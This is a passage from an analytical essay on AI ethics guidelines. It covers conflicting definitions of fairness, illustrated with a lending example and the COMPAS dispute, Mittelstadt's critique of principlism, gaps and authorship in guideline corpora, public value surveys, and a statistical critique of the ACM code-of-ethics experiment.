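| Defaulters flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Repayers flagged by mistake | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| Share of defaulters missed | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 200 = 20% |
| Share of repayers flagged (false positive rate) | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

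A person in group A who would have repaid is four times as likely to be refused as a similar person in group B. No programming error caused this. If *p* is the base rate, *v* the share of flags that are correct and *m* the share of true cases missed, then

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

The software catches a fraction 1 − *m* of defaulters. For every correct flag it produces (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones, which fall on people who would have repaid, a fraction 1 − *p* of the group. For group A the formula gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and for group B 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. When *v* and *m* are the same for both groups, the false positive rates can match only if the base rates match, the software never flags anyone wrongly, or it catches no defaulters.

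Two lenders could both promise to be fair and mean different things. The first means that a flag should be equally reliable in both groups and should catch the same share of defaulters. The table meets that definition. The second means that people who would repay should run the same risk of a wrongful refusal in both groups, and the table does not meet that one. The second lender could demand stronger evidence before flagging anyone in group A. To bring the false positive rate there down to 5%, or 25 people, it might have to catch only 250 defaulters in group A instead of 400. Its flags would then be correct 91% of the time in group A and 80% in group B, and it would miss half of the defaulters in group A and a fifth in group B, so it would fail both parts of the first lender's definition.

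A third lender might take fairness to mean equal refusal rates. It would object to both systems, since the first refuses 50% of group A and 20% of group B, and the second refuses 27.5% and 20%.

Better software narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If 95% of flags were correct and the software missed only 5% of defaulters, the false positive rates would fall to 5% and 1.25%. Far fewer people would be wrongly flagged, but non-defaulters in group A would still be four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

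Statisticians worked out this relation during the dispute over the COMPAS risk scores. Journalists had objected to the higher false positive rate for black defendants. The developer replied that black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Both could be right, because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the two groups. Those records depend on whom the police arrest, so a critic might reasonably reject them as a measure of who reoffends. But that would be a further argument about fairness, and a document that only promises to avoid unfair bias does not help to settle it.

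### Conflicts inside a single document

Even if everyone agreed on what each principle meant, two principles in the same document could still require opposite things. Jobin and colleagues point to the demand for ever larger and more diverse datasets to remove bias, which is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. They cite Microsoft's chatbot guidelines both among the documents that call for accurate, complete and diverse training data and among those that ask developers to collect as little data as possible.

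The lending example shows the conflict. To measure its false positive rate for group B, a lender has to record who belongs to the group, which may mean recording people's ethnicity or religion. It also needs records for enough members. Suppose it has records for 100 members, of whom 80 would repay, and it wrongly flags four of the 80. Its estimate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 12%, which is too wide to tell whether its software treats group B well or badly. To narrow the interval to one percentage point on either side, the lender would need about 1,800 people who would repay, or about 2,300 members of group B in total. If the group is a small minority, the lender has to gather sensitive information about a large share of it.

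Some documents specify which consideration takes priority, but only for particular cases. Google ruled out weapons regardless of their benefits, but for most other uses it promised only to compare benefits with risks. The European Commission's expert group acknowledged that its principles may conflict and asked developers to reason about the trade-offs and document them. It did not allow some rights, such as human dignity, to be traded off at all. The lender still cannot tell from this guidance whether to collect data on ethnicity. Across their whole corpus, Jobin and colleagues found it unclear which principles should take priority and how to resolve conflicts between them. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on the ethics of AI agents for software engineers, describes practitioners as facing the same problem seven years later.

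Medical ethics offers a partial answer in principlism, its best-known approach, which starts from the four medical principles that AI4People adopted and leaves people to specify and balance them in each case. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) takes from it six conditions that any balancing must meet. In the version by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whoever overrides a principle must have good reasons, a realistic prospect of achieving the aim, and no morally better alternative. They must also infringe the principle as little as the aim allows, minimize the bad effects, and treat everyone affected impartially.

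The conditions would stop a lender from collecting customers' ethnicity for bias tests and then selling it to advertisers. They might also require it to delete the data after each test. But they would not settle whether 2,300 records are too many. An engineer and a privacy officer could accept all six conditions and still disagree about what the smallest infringement is.

A legislature can decide which principle gives way when two conflict. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts fairness ahead of privacy in a limited case by allowing providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. But the Act does not choose between the two lenders' definitions of fairness.

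### Mittelstadt's argument, step by step

The dispute over whether shared principles are worth having turns largely on how much of this disagreement people can work out later. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, made the best-known case for doubt. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Organisations have agreed on abstract principles for AI that closely resemble the four principles of medical ethics.
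2. Words such as "fairness" and "dignity" are "essentially contested concepts": people can hold conflicting interpretations of them rationally and sincerely, because they start from different political and philosophical beliefs.
3. Different interpretations require different conduct, and this becomes apparent only when someone applies them.
4. So agreement on the words does not establish agreement on what to do.
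5. Someone has to turn the words into rules and then into technical requirements. Each stage involves a new value judgement, which needs its own justification. Consensus on the original principle does not supply one.
6. Medicine has the shared aims, history, methods and sanctions to make such judgements and enforce them. AI development does not.
7. AI principles are therefore unlikely to succeed as medical principles have.

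The first five steps are strong. The lending example is an instance of the third, and the fourth follows directly. The fifth is perhaps the most useful, because it shows that a company cannot defend its choice of error rate by pointing out that everybody believes in fairness.

The sixth step is a factual claim about conditions in 2019, and the seventh depends on it. Mittelstadt divides the sixth claim into four differences between medicine and AI development, and some of these have changed more than others.

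The first is the lack of a common aim. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, at least in principle, and a doctor has a fiduciary duty, a legal or professional obligation to put the patient's interests first. An AI company's principal duty of this kind is to its shareholders. Hospitals also have budgets to meet, and private companies develop many medicines, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation prevents those pressures from overriding patients' welfare. He concedes that one could call the principled approach a success if AI ethics produced a unified legal framework with clear duties to users and the people whose data a system uses.

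The AI Act meets part of that description. It is a general framework that obliges providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but it does not make them put an applicant's interests before their own. In lending, the software company's client is the lender, and an applicant harmed by a wrong prediction is not a party to their contract. Mittelstadt's first difference therefore remains, but civil engineering suggests that a common aim matters less if enforcement is good. An engineer's client can also have interests at odds with those of the people who will use a bridge, and society protects those people through building codes and licences.

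Mittelstadt's second difference between medicine and AI development concerns their history and professional norms. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847, and later versions give detailed guidance on many practices. Some of the main changes in medical ethics came after atrocities and scandals, such as the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed the Nazis' experiments on prisoners. The codes of the main computing associations are short and theoretical by comparison. AI developers come from many disciplines and seldom see the people their systems affect. Large teams build these systems, so faults are rarely traceable to one person.

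This has improved only a little over time. The frontier safety frameworks some large developers now publish show that norms can form, at least on paper, when a few companies face similar risks and outsiders watch them closely. But a small company that sells hiring software has no comparable account of what a good developer would do about the software's error rates. If anything, Mittelstadt's point about the variety of people and purposes in AI has become stronger as AI has spread into more occupations.

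The third difference is that AI lacked proven methods for putting principles into practice. Doctors rarely consult the four principles directly. They rely on hospital policies, precedents and ethics committees, which already incorporate them. AI researchers had many methods for bringing values into design, but had tried them mostly in universities, without the pressure to ship a product. The methods also tended to prescribe a process, such as consulting the people affected, without ensuring that the finished system had any particular property.

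The shortage of methods is no longer so obvious. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) describes overlapping demands from standards bodies, industry groups and governments, with regulators increasingly delegating work to the organisations that write standards. A company today may find it harder to choose a framework than to find one. But Mittelstadt asked for methods proven in real development, and having many frameworks is not evidence that any of them works. Delegation also leaves the contested choice to the standards organisations. If a committee of engineers decides which error rate a lender must equalise, it has settled a political question, perhaps without realising it.

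Finally, doctors are more accountable than software developers. A negligent doctor can lose her licence, and her patient can sue. In most countries anyone may write software, and computing associations can do no more than expel a member, who can carry on working. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of workplace behaviour which found that a code of conduct has a discernible effect only when an organisation enforces it and makes it part of its culture. He proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with public-sector products such as police facial recognition.

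This difference has narrowed most, although not in the way Mittelstadt proposed. Under the AI Act, which takes effect in stages, regulators can fine companies up to 7% of their worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. The sanctions fall on companies, and individual developers still need no licence. Sanctions also vary by region. According to the *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) from Cambridge University's Bennett School, the EU relies on legal compliance to reduce bias, whereas ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, uses voluntary standards and notices to users. Mittelstadt's 2019 description is still fairly accurate for much of the world.

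### The case for general principles

In 2019, Luciano Floridi, who led AI4People's work, and Josh Cowls defended shared principles, offering the same five as a common framework within which governments and industries could develop laws, standards and good practice for particular sectors. On this view, generality is useful because a text that specified an error rate for lenders would not help a hospital, and people who preferred a different measure would not sign it. Mittelstadt can accept most of this, since he too thinks that principles focus debate and that the real work begins with resolving conflicts. He objects to people celebrating the agreement as if that work were done.

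Another defence of principles is that they can affect conduct before anyone turns them into rules. Medical students repeatedly hear "do no harm", even though it is too obvious to need saying and too broad to decide a hard case, such as whether a doctor may help a patient to die. The repetition shapes what they notice and what their colleagues will tolerate. Doctors once assumed that they knew best. Respect for the patient's autonomy is no more precise, but it changed what doctors thought they owed patients. It also affects how they follow rules. A doctor who believes in autonomy will check that her patient has understood the treatment, while one who does not may be satisfied with a signature on the consent form. If the same applies to software engineers, a regulation on bias will work better in a company whose staff already care about fairness, even if they have never defined it.

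This defence is plausible, and it answers the charge that vague principles must be useless, since medical principles are vague too. The American philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert complained in 1990 that medical principles served at best as checklists of issues worth remembering, yet doctors kept using them. But the comparison relies on a feature of medicine that Mittelstadt says AI lacks. Medical students absorb the principles over years of common training, under seniors who can end their careers, while an engineer may see her employer's principles once, on a web page. The defence therefore needs evidence that AI principles change what developers notice or tolerate, which an analogy with medicine can't provide.

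The Bennett School offers a more political defence, arguing that regions can cooperate without adopting a single regulatory model because what rules do matters more than the form they take. Shared principles would then be valuable as a link between European law and Southeast Asian voluntary standards. This argument works only if the different forms have the same effect. A binding rule and a voluntary standard might both aim to reduce bias, but if a lender can ignore the standard, an applicant in Jakarta has less protection than one in Paris. If the two regimes measured bias differently, a system could pass in one and fail in the other even if both strictly enforced their rules.

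Other critics doubt that AI needs principles of its own. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) objects that AI principlism encourages people to treat AI as new moral ground that needs principles developed from scratch. Lending, hiring and medicine already have norms, some of them much more specific than "be fair". A lender might learn more from the law and customs of consumer credit than from a general document on AI. Relying on existing norms would leave fewer open questions, but they were not always written with software in mind. A rule written for loan officers, whose error rates nobody could calculate, may not specify which error rates should be equal.

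*(No) Separation of Concerns* proposes going beyond principles to moral theories such as utilitarianism and duty ethics. A utilitarian lender would estimate the harm from wrongful refusals and from defaults, then choose the system with the smallest total. A lender who believed in duties might reject that system if it made honest applicants in one group bear a greater risk. Both would have better reasons for their choices than a company that had only the word "fairness", but they would still build different systems.

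Few on either side believe that principles are enough on their own. They disagree about what happens when principles come first. Defenders expect them to prepare people for later rules, while Mittelstadt worries that they give policymakers a reason not to make any. The history of medical research gives some support to both views. The Nuremberg Code required the voluntary consent of research subjects in 1947, but American public health doctors went on withholding treatment from black men with syphilis in the Tuskegee study for another 25 years, until a newspaper exposed it in 1972. In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which required ethics review of federally funded research and created a commission to identify the principles behind it. The commission set out those principles, which researchers still learn, in the Belmont Report in 1978, four years after the law.

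## What is left out, and who wrote the documents

Almost all issuers mention fairness, though they disagree over what it means. Other values appear in far fewer documents. *Artificial Intelligence*, the 2019 survey of 84 documents, found sustainability in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6. In the later corpus of 200, labour rights appear in 39 documents, truthfulness in 17, intellectual property in 14 and children's rights in 12, going by the percentages in Architecture & Governance's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus Over the Ethical Use of AI*.

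Three documents in that corpus, about 2%, focus mainly on long-term risk, such as people losing control of a superintelligent system. Corrêa and colleagues' breakdown by type of institution implies that two came from universities or research institutes and one from a non-profit. Another 52% of the documents deal with both short-term and long-term problems. But the team's examples for that group include job losses, autonomous weapons and environmental damage, so the figure doesn't show how many issuers had thought about superintelligence.

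### Hagendorff's list, and his explanation for it

Hagendorff compiled the best-known list of omissions. He found that only the Montréal declaration dealt with democratic control of AI, and that hardly any document discussed political abuse such as automated propaganda, deepfakes and election fraud. None discussed machine consciousness or the dependence of university research on corporate money, and none examined in detail where algorithms decide better or worse than people.

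He also found that issuers praised AI's contribution to a sustainable society but ignored its "hidden" costs, which include lithium mining, electronic waste, energy use, and the low-paid "clickworkers" who label training data and remove offensive content. Only one of his 21 documents, the AI Now Institute's 2018 report, covered them. He marked military use as covered in seven documents, including Google's principles, although it is often listed as another omission.

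One item on the list is wrong. Hagendorff wrote that none of the documents discussed existential threats or the danger of a malevolent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches people at most intellectual work. But his corpus includes the Asilomar principles, which call for planning against existential risks, and OpenAI's Charter, which is about AGI and warns of a race to build it without time for safety precautions. Perhaps he meant that no document discussed a hostile machine at length, but his summary is still misleading.

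Hagendorff attributes the omissions to issuers favouring problems that engineers can fix. In a preprint, Corrêa and colleagues extend this explanation to truthfulness and labour rights, two of the rarest values, which organisations have almost no idea how to tackle.

The counts support this only in part. Of Hagendorff's six most common issues, privacy, fairness and safety fit well, and transparency fits to some extent. He also treated accountability as a technical matter, but software can explain a decision without anyone having to answer for it. The common good, as noted earlier, does not fit at all. Explainability, which has a research field of its own, appears in only 10 documents, the same number as solidarity and inclusion. Energy use is an even clearer exception. Developers can measure it and reduce it with better chips or smaller models, yet almost none of the documents mentioned it.

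Issuers wrote mostly about what a finished system does to the people it is used on, and much less about how companies build and pay for it. The neglected topics of data labelling, mining, corporate research funding and whistleblower protection (in two documents) all concern how companies build and pay for systems. This account explains the silence on energy better than Hagendorff's does. It doesn't explain why so few issuers discussed propaganda, which is a use of finished systems, and 21 documents are too few to settle the matter.

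### What an absence can show

A low count may reflect the coder's categories more than the documents. *Artificial Intelligence* gives sustainability its own category and finds it in 17% of documents. Hagendorff combined sustainability with the common good and well-being, and found that category in 71% of his documents. His separate category for hidden costs, which covers energy and resources, appears in 5%. A reader could cite any of these three figures for how often documents mention the environment. Solidarity varies in the same way, from 7% on its own to 48% when Hagendorff combined it with inclusion and social cohesion.

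The rarest values may be missing from the results. Corrêa's team set a threshold of more than ten mentions, which children's rights, with 12 documents, only just passed. A value mentioned by ten issuers would have been dropped or merged into a broader one. Solidarity was on the team's starting list of principles but isn't named among the final 17.

The languages that reviewers can read also affect which documents they find. AlgorithmWatch's inventory had no documents from Latin America, and *Artificial Intelligence* found no independent issuer in South America. Corrêa's team, based largely in Brazil and able to read Portuguese and Spanish, found seven Latin American documents. Some may have been published after the earlier searches ended, but a team that could not read them would probably have missed them anyway.

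What a document omits also depends on when it was written. An issuer writing about credit scoring in 2018, before people used chatbots to look up facts, had little reason to require truthful output from software. Some omissions are harmless because other rules or guidance cover the subject. A company in a country with strong labour law doesn't need an AI principle that repeats it, and UNICEF has published separate guidance on AI and children.

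A topic's absence is more informative when researchers looked for it from the start and counted even passing mentions. Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, did this for 25 topics in 112 documents from 2016 to 2019. Two people separately coded each document, scoring every topic 0 if it was absent, 1 for a minor mention and 2 for a substantive discussion. The lowest scores went to cultural sensitivity, AGI and existential threats, psychological impacts, misinformation, AI's effect on relations between people, and relationships between people and robots. Most of the documents that did discuss AGI called the risk uncertain or unrealistic. The low scores are good evidence that issuers gave these subjects low priority at the time, but they cannot show whether issuers had considered including them and decided against it.

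### Where the writers came from

The United States and Britain produced 34 of the 84 documents covered in *Artificial Intelligence*. No African or South American organisation issued any of them, except through international bodies. The larger corpus is hardly more balanced. Of its 200 documents, 132 come from Western Europe and North America, including 58 from the United States, 24 from Britain and 20 from Germany. Another 11 come from China, 8 from Japan, and one each from India and the whole of Africa.

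These shares do not match the amount of AI research in each country. According to figures that Corrêa and colleagues quote, China published about 102,000 AI-related papers in 2019 and the United States about 74,000. The team suspects that its limited range of languages, its search methods and its decision to look for "guidelines" contributed to the mismatch. African governments, for example, had been making rules in other forms. Kiemde and Kora, whose review the team cites, counted 17 of the African Union's 55 members with laws on data protection and privacy, and Mauritius had already published an AI strategy.

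Most documents do not name their authors. For the third or so that do, Corrêa's team ran the names through software that guesses gender and identified 549 men and 281 women (34%). Hagendorff found 43 women among 116 named authors (37%). Without the three AI Now reports, which come from an institute led by women, that share falls to 31%.

Hagendorff interpreted these numbers using the psychologist Carol Gilligan's 1982 argument that men tend to approach moral problems through rules and justice, and women through care for particular people and relationships. He suggested that the focus on accountability, privacy and fairness reflects the male approach, and that this is why documents seldom discuss care, help or ecological networks. As evidence, he cited the AI Now reports, which describe AI as part of a network of workers, resources and institutions.

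That is weak support, because one institute wrote all three reports, and its interest in the social effects of AI could explain their content just as well as its authors' gender could. The evidence for Gilligan's theory is also weak. Jaffee and Hyde combined the results of more than a hundred studies in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation* (2000) and found only small differences between men and women. Still, men wrote most of the signed documents, and it is reasonable to complain about who was consulted, whether or not women would have chosen other principles.

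Nationality and gender also reveal little about how widely the authors consulted. *Artificial Intelligence* lists the Montréal declaration as a single Canadian document, but *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* describes the extensive public consultation behind it. Schiff and colleagues found that about half of public-sector documents came from highly participatory processes, with workshops, public comments or several rounds of drafting. About three-quarters of company documents came from a single organisation or a small closed group. The team relied on what each document disclosed, so a company that consulted widely but didn't mention it would count as closed.

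A document may explain how it was drafted without justifying its content. Knight, in *Understanding use of evidence in AI ethics guidelines development* (2025), reviewed 47 sets of guidelines, chosen with AI and education in mind. Of these, 79% explained how they were developed, but only 29% discussed evidence for the principles they drew on.

### Governments, companies and NGOs

The leading principle in Corrêa's corpus is transparency among governments, reliability and safety among companies, and fairness among civil society organisations. A leading principle reveals little about the rest of the list, however. Schiff and colleagues compared all 25 of their topics across 54 public-sector documents, 26 from companies and 32 from non-governmental organisations (NGOs), a category that included universities and professional bodies.

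| | Public sector | Companies | NGOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics covered, out of 25 | 16.6 | 12 | 15.5 |
| Average score per topic (0 to 2) | 1.02 | 0.76 | 1.02 |
| Average length in pages | 39 | 14 | 46 |
| Apply at least one specific law to AI | More than half | About one in five | About one in three |
| Distinctive emphasis | Unemployment, economic growth | Trust, social responsibility, problems with technical fixes | Accountability, misuse, misinformation |

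Schiff and colleagues suggest that companies' narrower coverage may point to superficial engagement, but their figures also allow a milder reading. Company documents are about a third as long as the others, so they cover more topics per page. When the team excluded topics that a document never mentioned, the three groups' average scores were close, at roughly 1.5 to 1.6. Companies therefore treated the topics they chose about as fully as the other groups did, on a scale that made allowance for short documents.

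The choice of subjects is harder to excuse. Unemployment is a central worry for governments, which pay benefits and can lose elections over it. Companies say little about it, even though their products may cause it. A software firm decides what to automate and whether to warn its customers' staff, so it could make commitments on both even if it has no power over the labour market. The emphasis on problems with technical fixes also fits Hagendorff's explanation better than his own counts do, perhaps because companies employ the engineers who would carry out the fixes.

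### Proposals from outside Europe and North America

A survey that sorts every document into the same few categories can hide what is distinctive about some of them. The Chinese government's Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI, issued in 2019, begin with "harmony and friendliness" and include shared responsibility and "agile governance", meaning that rules should change as the technology does. The survey *Artificial Intelligence* has no label for harmony. A researcher sorting the document would have to label it as peace, which counts as beneficence, or as social cohesion, which counts as solidarity.

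Chinese writing on AI ethics draws on European texts, though, so the two are not separate traditions. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* examined Chinese academic writing on AI and found 110 publications that referred to ethical guidelines. Of these, 43 mentioned the EU's data protection regulation and 40 mentioned the European expert group's guidelines, while 21 mentioned the Chinese government's own principles. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics appeared in 37. Chinese scholars cited European texts much more often than American ones.

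Some African writers object that most AI ethics starts from the individual. Sabelo Mhlambi's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) starts instead from ubuntu, a southern African philosophy which holds that a person becomes a person through other people. Mhlambi argues that AI developers have inherited a Western picture of the person as a separate, rational individual, and so overlook harm to the relationships that make up a community. On this view, a lender could obtain each applicant's consent, equalise its error rates across groups and still do wrong, for example by using data about a borrower's relatives in a way that makes people wary of one another. A document that defines privacy as individual control over data would not cover this harm.

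Kiemde and Kora are more concerned with power. According to Corrêa and colleagues' summary, Kiemde and Kora describe AI in Africa as controlled by Western monopolies and report that foreign organisations have abused Africans by experimenting on them with AI systems. A principle requiring each product to be fair would not address that complaint, which is about who owns the products and who bears the risk of testing them.

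Elsewhere, the documents differ in their priorities. India's 2018 national strategy, with the slogan "AI for All", chose agriculture as one of its five main areas. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, summarising earlier work by Schiff's team, notes that ethics documents largely ignored agriculture and tourism, both important in poorer countries. South Korea's 2020 national standards made solidarity one of ten requirements. *Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence ethical principles* (2026) revisits the country's principles after five years and observes that, after 2020, governments generally moved from stating principles to writing detailed guidance for companies.

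### What the public says it values

Few of the people who wrote AI ethics documents on the public's behalf had asked the public for its views. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 743 people chosen to match the US census, 755 crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners. After those who failed more than one attention check were excluded, 516, 607 and 140 remained. Participants first picked the five most important values for AI from a list of twelve. They then rated values and chose between conflicting ones in four settings: medical diagnosis, bank loans, advertising and film recommendations.

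Safety was clearly the most popular principle in the representative sample, where 76% put it among their five. More than 60% also chose privacy, accountability and performance, meaning that the system does its job well. Performance was not one of the eleven principles in *Artificial Intelligence*; the researchers added it because developers care about it. Fewer than 60% of the public chose transparency, the most common principle in *Artificial Intelligence*. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often.

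People largely agreed on which values should come first when they conflict. Majorities in every group put safety before autonomy and transparency, and most respondents put privacy before performance and fairness. But the representative sample split almost evenly between performance and fairness. Across all groups, people preferred performance for medical diagnosis and film recommendations, and fairness for loans and advertising. A document that always ranked one of the two above the other would therefore go against most people's wishes in some settings.

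Practitioners also rated most values as less important than the public did. The difference was small, at most 0.10 on a scale where the reference group, white men in the representative sample, rated most values at about 0.8. About 15% of the gap reflects the smaller shares of women and black respondents among practitioners, since both groups tended to give higher ratings. Women made up 40% of practitioners and 52% of the representative sample, and black respondents made up 2.2% and 15%. Political views accounted for 27% of the difference between practitioners and the public on fairness, since 52% of practitioners called themselves liberal, against 26% of the representative sample. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness before performance.

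The practitioner sample is the weakest part of the study. Of the 175 practitioners, 156 answered an open call on Twitter and 19 came through mailing lists at one large technology company. People who volunteer for a survey on AI ethics may care about it more than their colleagues do, so the true gap in ratings may be wider. The questionnaire also couldn't show why people gave their answers, so *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) followed it up with interviews.

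More recently, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, recruited 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia, and asked each to imagine using AI for medical treatment, a loan application or education. Participants made eleven choices between two systems, each described by four ethical features drawn at random from the eleven principles in *Artificial Intelligence*. The team used these choices to estimate a weight for every principle, with solidarity fixed at zero for comparison.

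| Principle | Users' weight | Documents that mention it (of 84) |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.23 | 47 |
| Justice and fairness | 0.18 | 68 |
| Transparency | 0.16 | 73 |
| Trust | 0.15 | 28 |
| Avoiding harm | 0.14 | 60 |
| Responsibility | 0.12 | 60 |
| Dignity | 0.08 | 13 |
| Doing good | 0.08 | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 0.05 | 34 |
| Sustainability | 0.02 | 14 |
| Solidarity | 0 | 6 |

The order in which users rank the values is fairly similar to the order of how often documents mention them, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. Users rank privacy and trust higher than issuers do, but the two values they want least, sustainability and solidarity, are also among the three that documents mention least.

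All these preferences are weak. In the team's model, the probability of choosing system A over system B is 1/(1 + e^−*d*), where *d* is A's total weight minus B's. If A offers privacy, B offers solidarity and the two are otherwise alike, *d* is 0.23 and people choose A 56% of the time.

Individual participants differed widely from the average. The team sorted them into four groups by their pattern of choices. For the 13% it called privacy-centric, the weight on privacy was 1.57, enough for them to choose A 83% of the time. Another 8% cared most about avoiding harm, and 32% gave moderate weight to most principles. The remaining 47% showed no clear preference for anything except responsibility. Carroll and colleagues call this group "ethically disengaged" and argue that regulators should protect it. The data don't justify that label, because people who clicked through quickly, or who found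 the short descriptions hard to tell apart, would produce the same result.

Careless answers may also affect the comparison between countries. Chinese participants gave privacy a weight of 0.08, against 0.37 in Australia, and were more likely to fall into the disengaged group. But they came from a different recruitment platform from everyone else, and careless answers shrink all the weights. Carelessness alone would not change the order of the weights, however, and in China fairness (0.14) and transparency (0.13) ranked above privacy. So there is some evidence that Chinese participants rank the principles differently, but little reason to conclude that Chinese users care less about ethics.

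Neither study shows that issuers were right to leave out solidarity or hidden labour. Carroll and colleagues asked people to choose a product for themselves, but solidarity mostly benefits someone else. The workers who label data for a loan system are not its users, and nobody asked for their views. *Politics by Automatic Means?* (2022) criticises AI ethics from the standpoint of working conditions and uses the usual lists of principles as a starting point for a different set about work, the Fairwork principles for AI. Jakesch and colleagues themselves say that opinion research can inform ethical reasoning but can't replace it.

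### Gaps filled since 2024, and a dispute between governments

Newer documents cover several of the missing subjects. The frontier safety frameworks described earlier deal with catastrophic risk at length. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec both ask models to be honest, making truthfulness more prominent than it was in 2018. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, has a chapter on copyright and asks developers to record the energy they use in training. The OECD's 2024 revision gives more attention to misinformation and the environment. That year the African Union also adopted a continental AI strategy that puts African development first.

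Clickwork and military use have received less attention. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence. Governments discuss military AI in separate meetings. At one in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a non-binding blueprint, but China did not.

Governments have also begun to disagree in public about general principles. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It covered the environment, jobs and the gap between rich and poor countries, which earlier documents had mostly left out. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security.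 The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

A year later, at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration, and this time the United States and Britain joined China and India. The American position had not softened, and Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. It could still sign because the declaration contained only voluntary measures.

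## Experiments on whether a code changes decisions

Few researchers have run experiments on whether giving developers a set of principles changes their decisions. The best-known experiment used a code of ethics for computing in general.

### The ACM experiment

In 2018, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) revised its code of ethics for the first time since 1992. The ACM says the code should serve as a basis for ethical decision-making. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether it does, with 63 third-year software engineering students and 105 American professionals who had at least five years' experience.

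Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of 34 students and 56 professionals that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other 29 students and 49 professionals that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 vignettes, each briefly describing a dilemma at work, in random order. For each vignette, they chose which of two actions they would take or said they were unsure.

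Most of the vignettes came from questions that programmers had posted on an online forum, on topics such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. The rest came from an earlier study of business students. Two resembled recent scandals, and one of these was based on the dispute between the self-driving car companies Waymo and Uber, which began after a Waymo engineer took code home and later left to work for Uber. In the vignette, a developer who needs more time can either copy data onto a personal hard drive and work at home or stay late at the office.

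| | Take the data home | Unsure | Stay late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students shown the code | 0 | 2 | 27 |
| Students in the control group | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| Professionals shown the code | 5 | 3 | 41 |
| Professionals in the control group | 6 | 3 | 47 |

In both groups of professionals, 84% chose to stay late. The other ten vignettes also showed no statistically significant difference for either students or professionals. The researchers also tracked whether students opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the page about the company. Excluding the two students who did neither did not change the result.

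### What the null result leaves open

Critics of AI principles often cite this experiment, and the title of NC State's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, makes the question sound settled. Murphy-Hill said more cautiously in the release that the team had been unable to find any effect.

The experiment was too small to find a modest one. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose that half of the control group would choose a certain action. With 49 and 56 people in the two groups, the smallest difference that a single comparison has 80% power to detect is about

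(1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.25 × (1/49 + 1/56)) = 0.27

or 27 percentage points. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, the 0.84 from the 80% target, and the square root is the standard error of the difference. For the students, the same calculation gives 35 points. If the code raised the share of professionals who chose the better action by 10 points, a single comparison would detect it only about one time in six. To reach 80% power for an effect that small, the team would have needed about 390 people in each group.

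These figures are generous because they leave out the team's correction for running 11 tests. If the code affected only one vignette, the *p*-value for that vignette would have to fall below 0.05/11, or about 0.0045, and the detectable difference among professionals would rise to 36 points. The correction was still right, because without it a code with no effect would have a 43% chance of producing at least one "significant" result in 11 independent tests.

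In the published counts, the widest gap among professionals was on an intellectual property dilemma, where 71% of those shown the code chose the first action, against 50% of the control group. That gap would be significant on its own, with a *p*-value of about 0.02, but it is not significant after the correction. The students showed no such gap (45% against 47%), so it was probably chance. On a dilemma about the responsibility to report, the difference was in the same direction for students and professionals. Across both groups, 74% of those shown the code chose the first action, against 62% of the others. That may also be chance, but a real shift of 12 points would matter in a workplace, and this experiment would usually have missed it.

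The team could have made better use of its data by giving each participant one score across all 11 vignettes. If a person's answers were unrelated to each other, the comparison of professionals would have had 80% power to detect an average shift of about 8 points. But this scoring would have required deciding which answer the ACM code supports in each case, and the team had deliberately favoured dilemmas on which people in a pilot study disagreed.

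In some vignettes, a code also had little room to improve decisions. Only 6 of the 56 professionals in the control group would have taken the data home, so even a code that stopped all of them would have lowered that share by just 11 percentage points.

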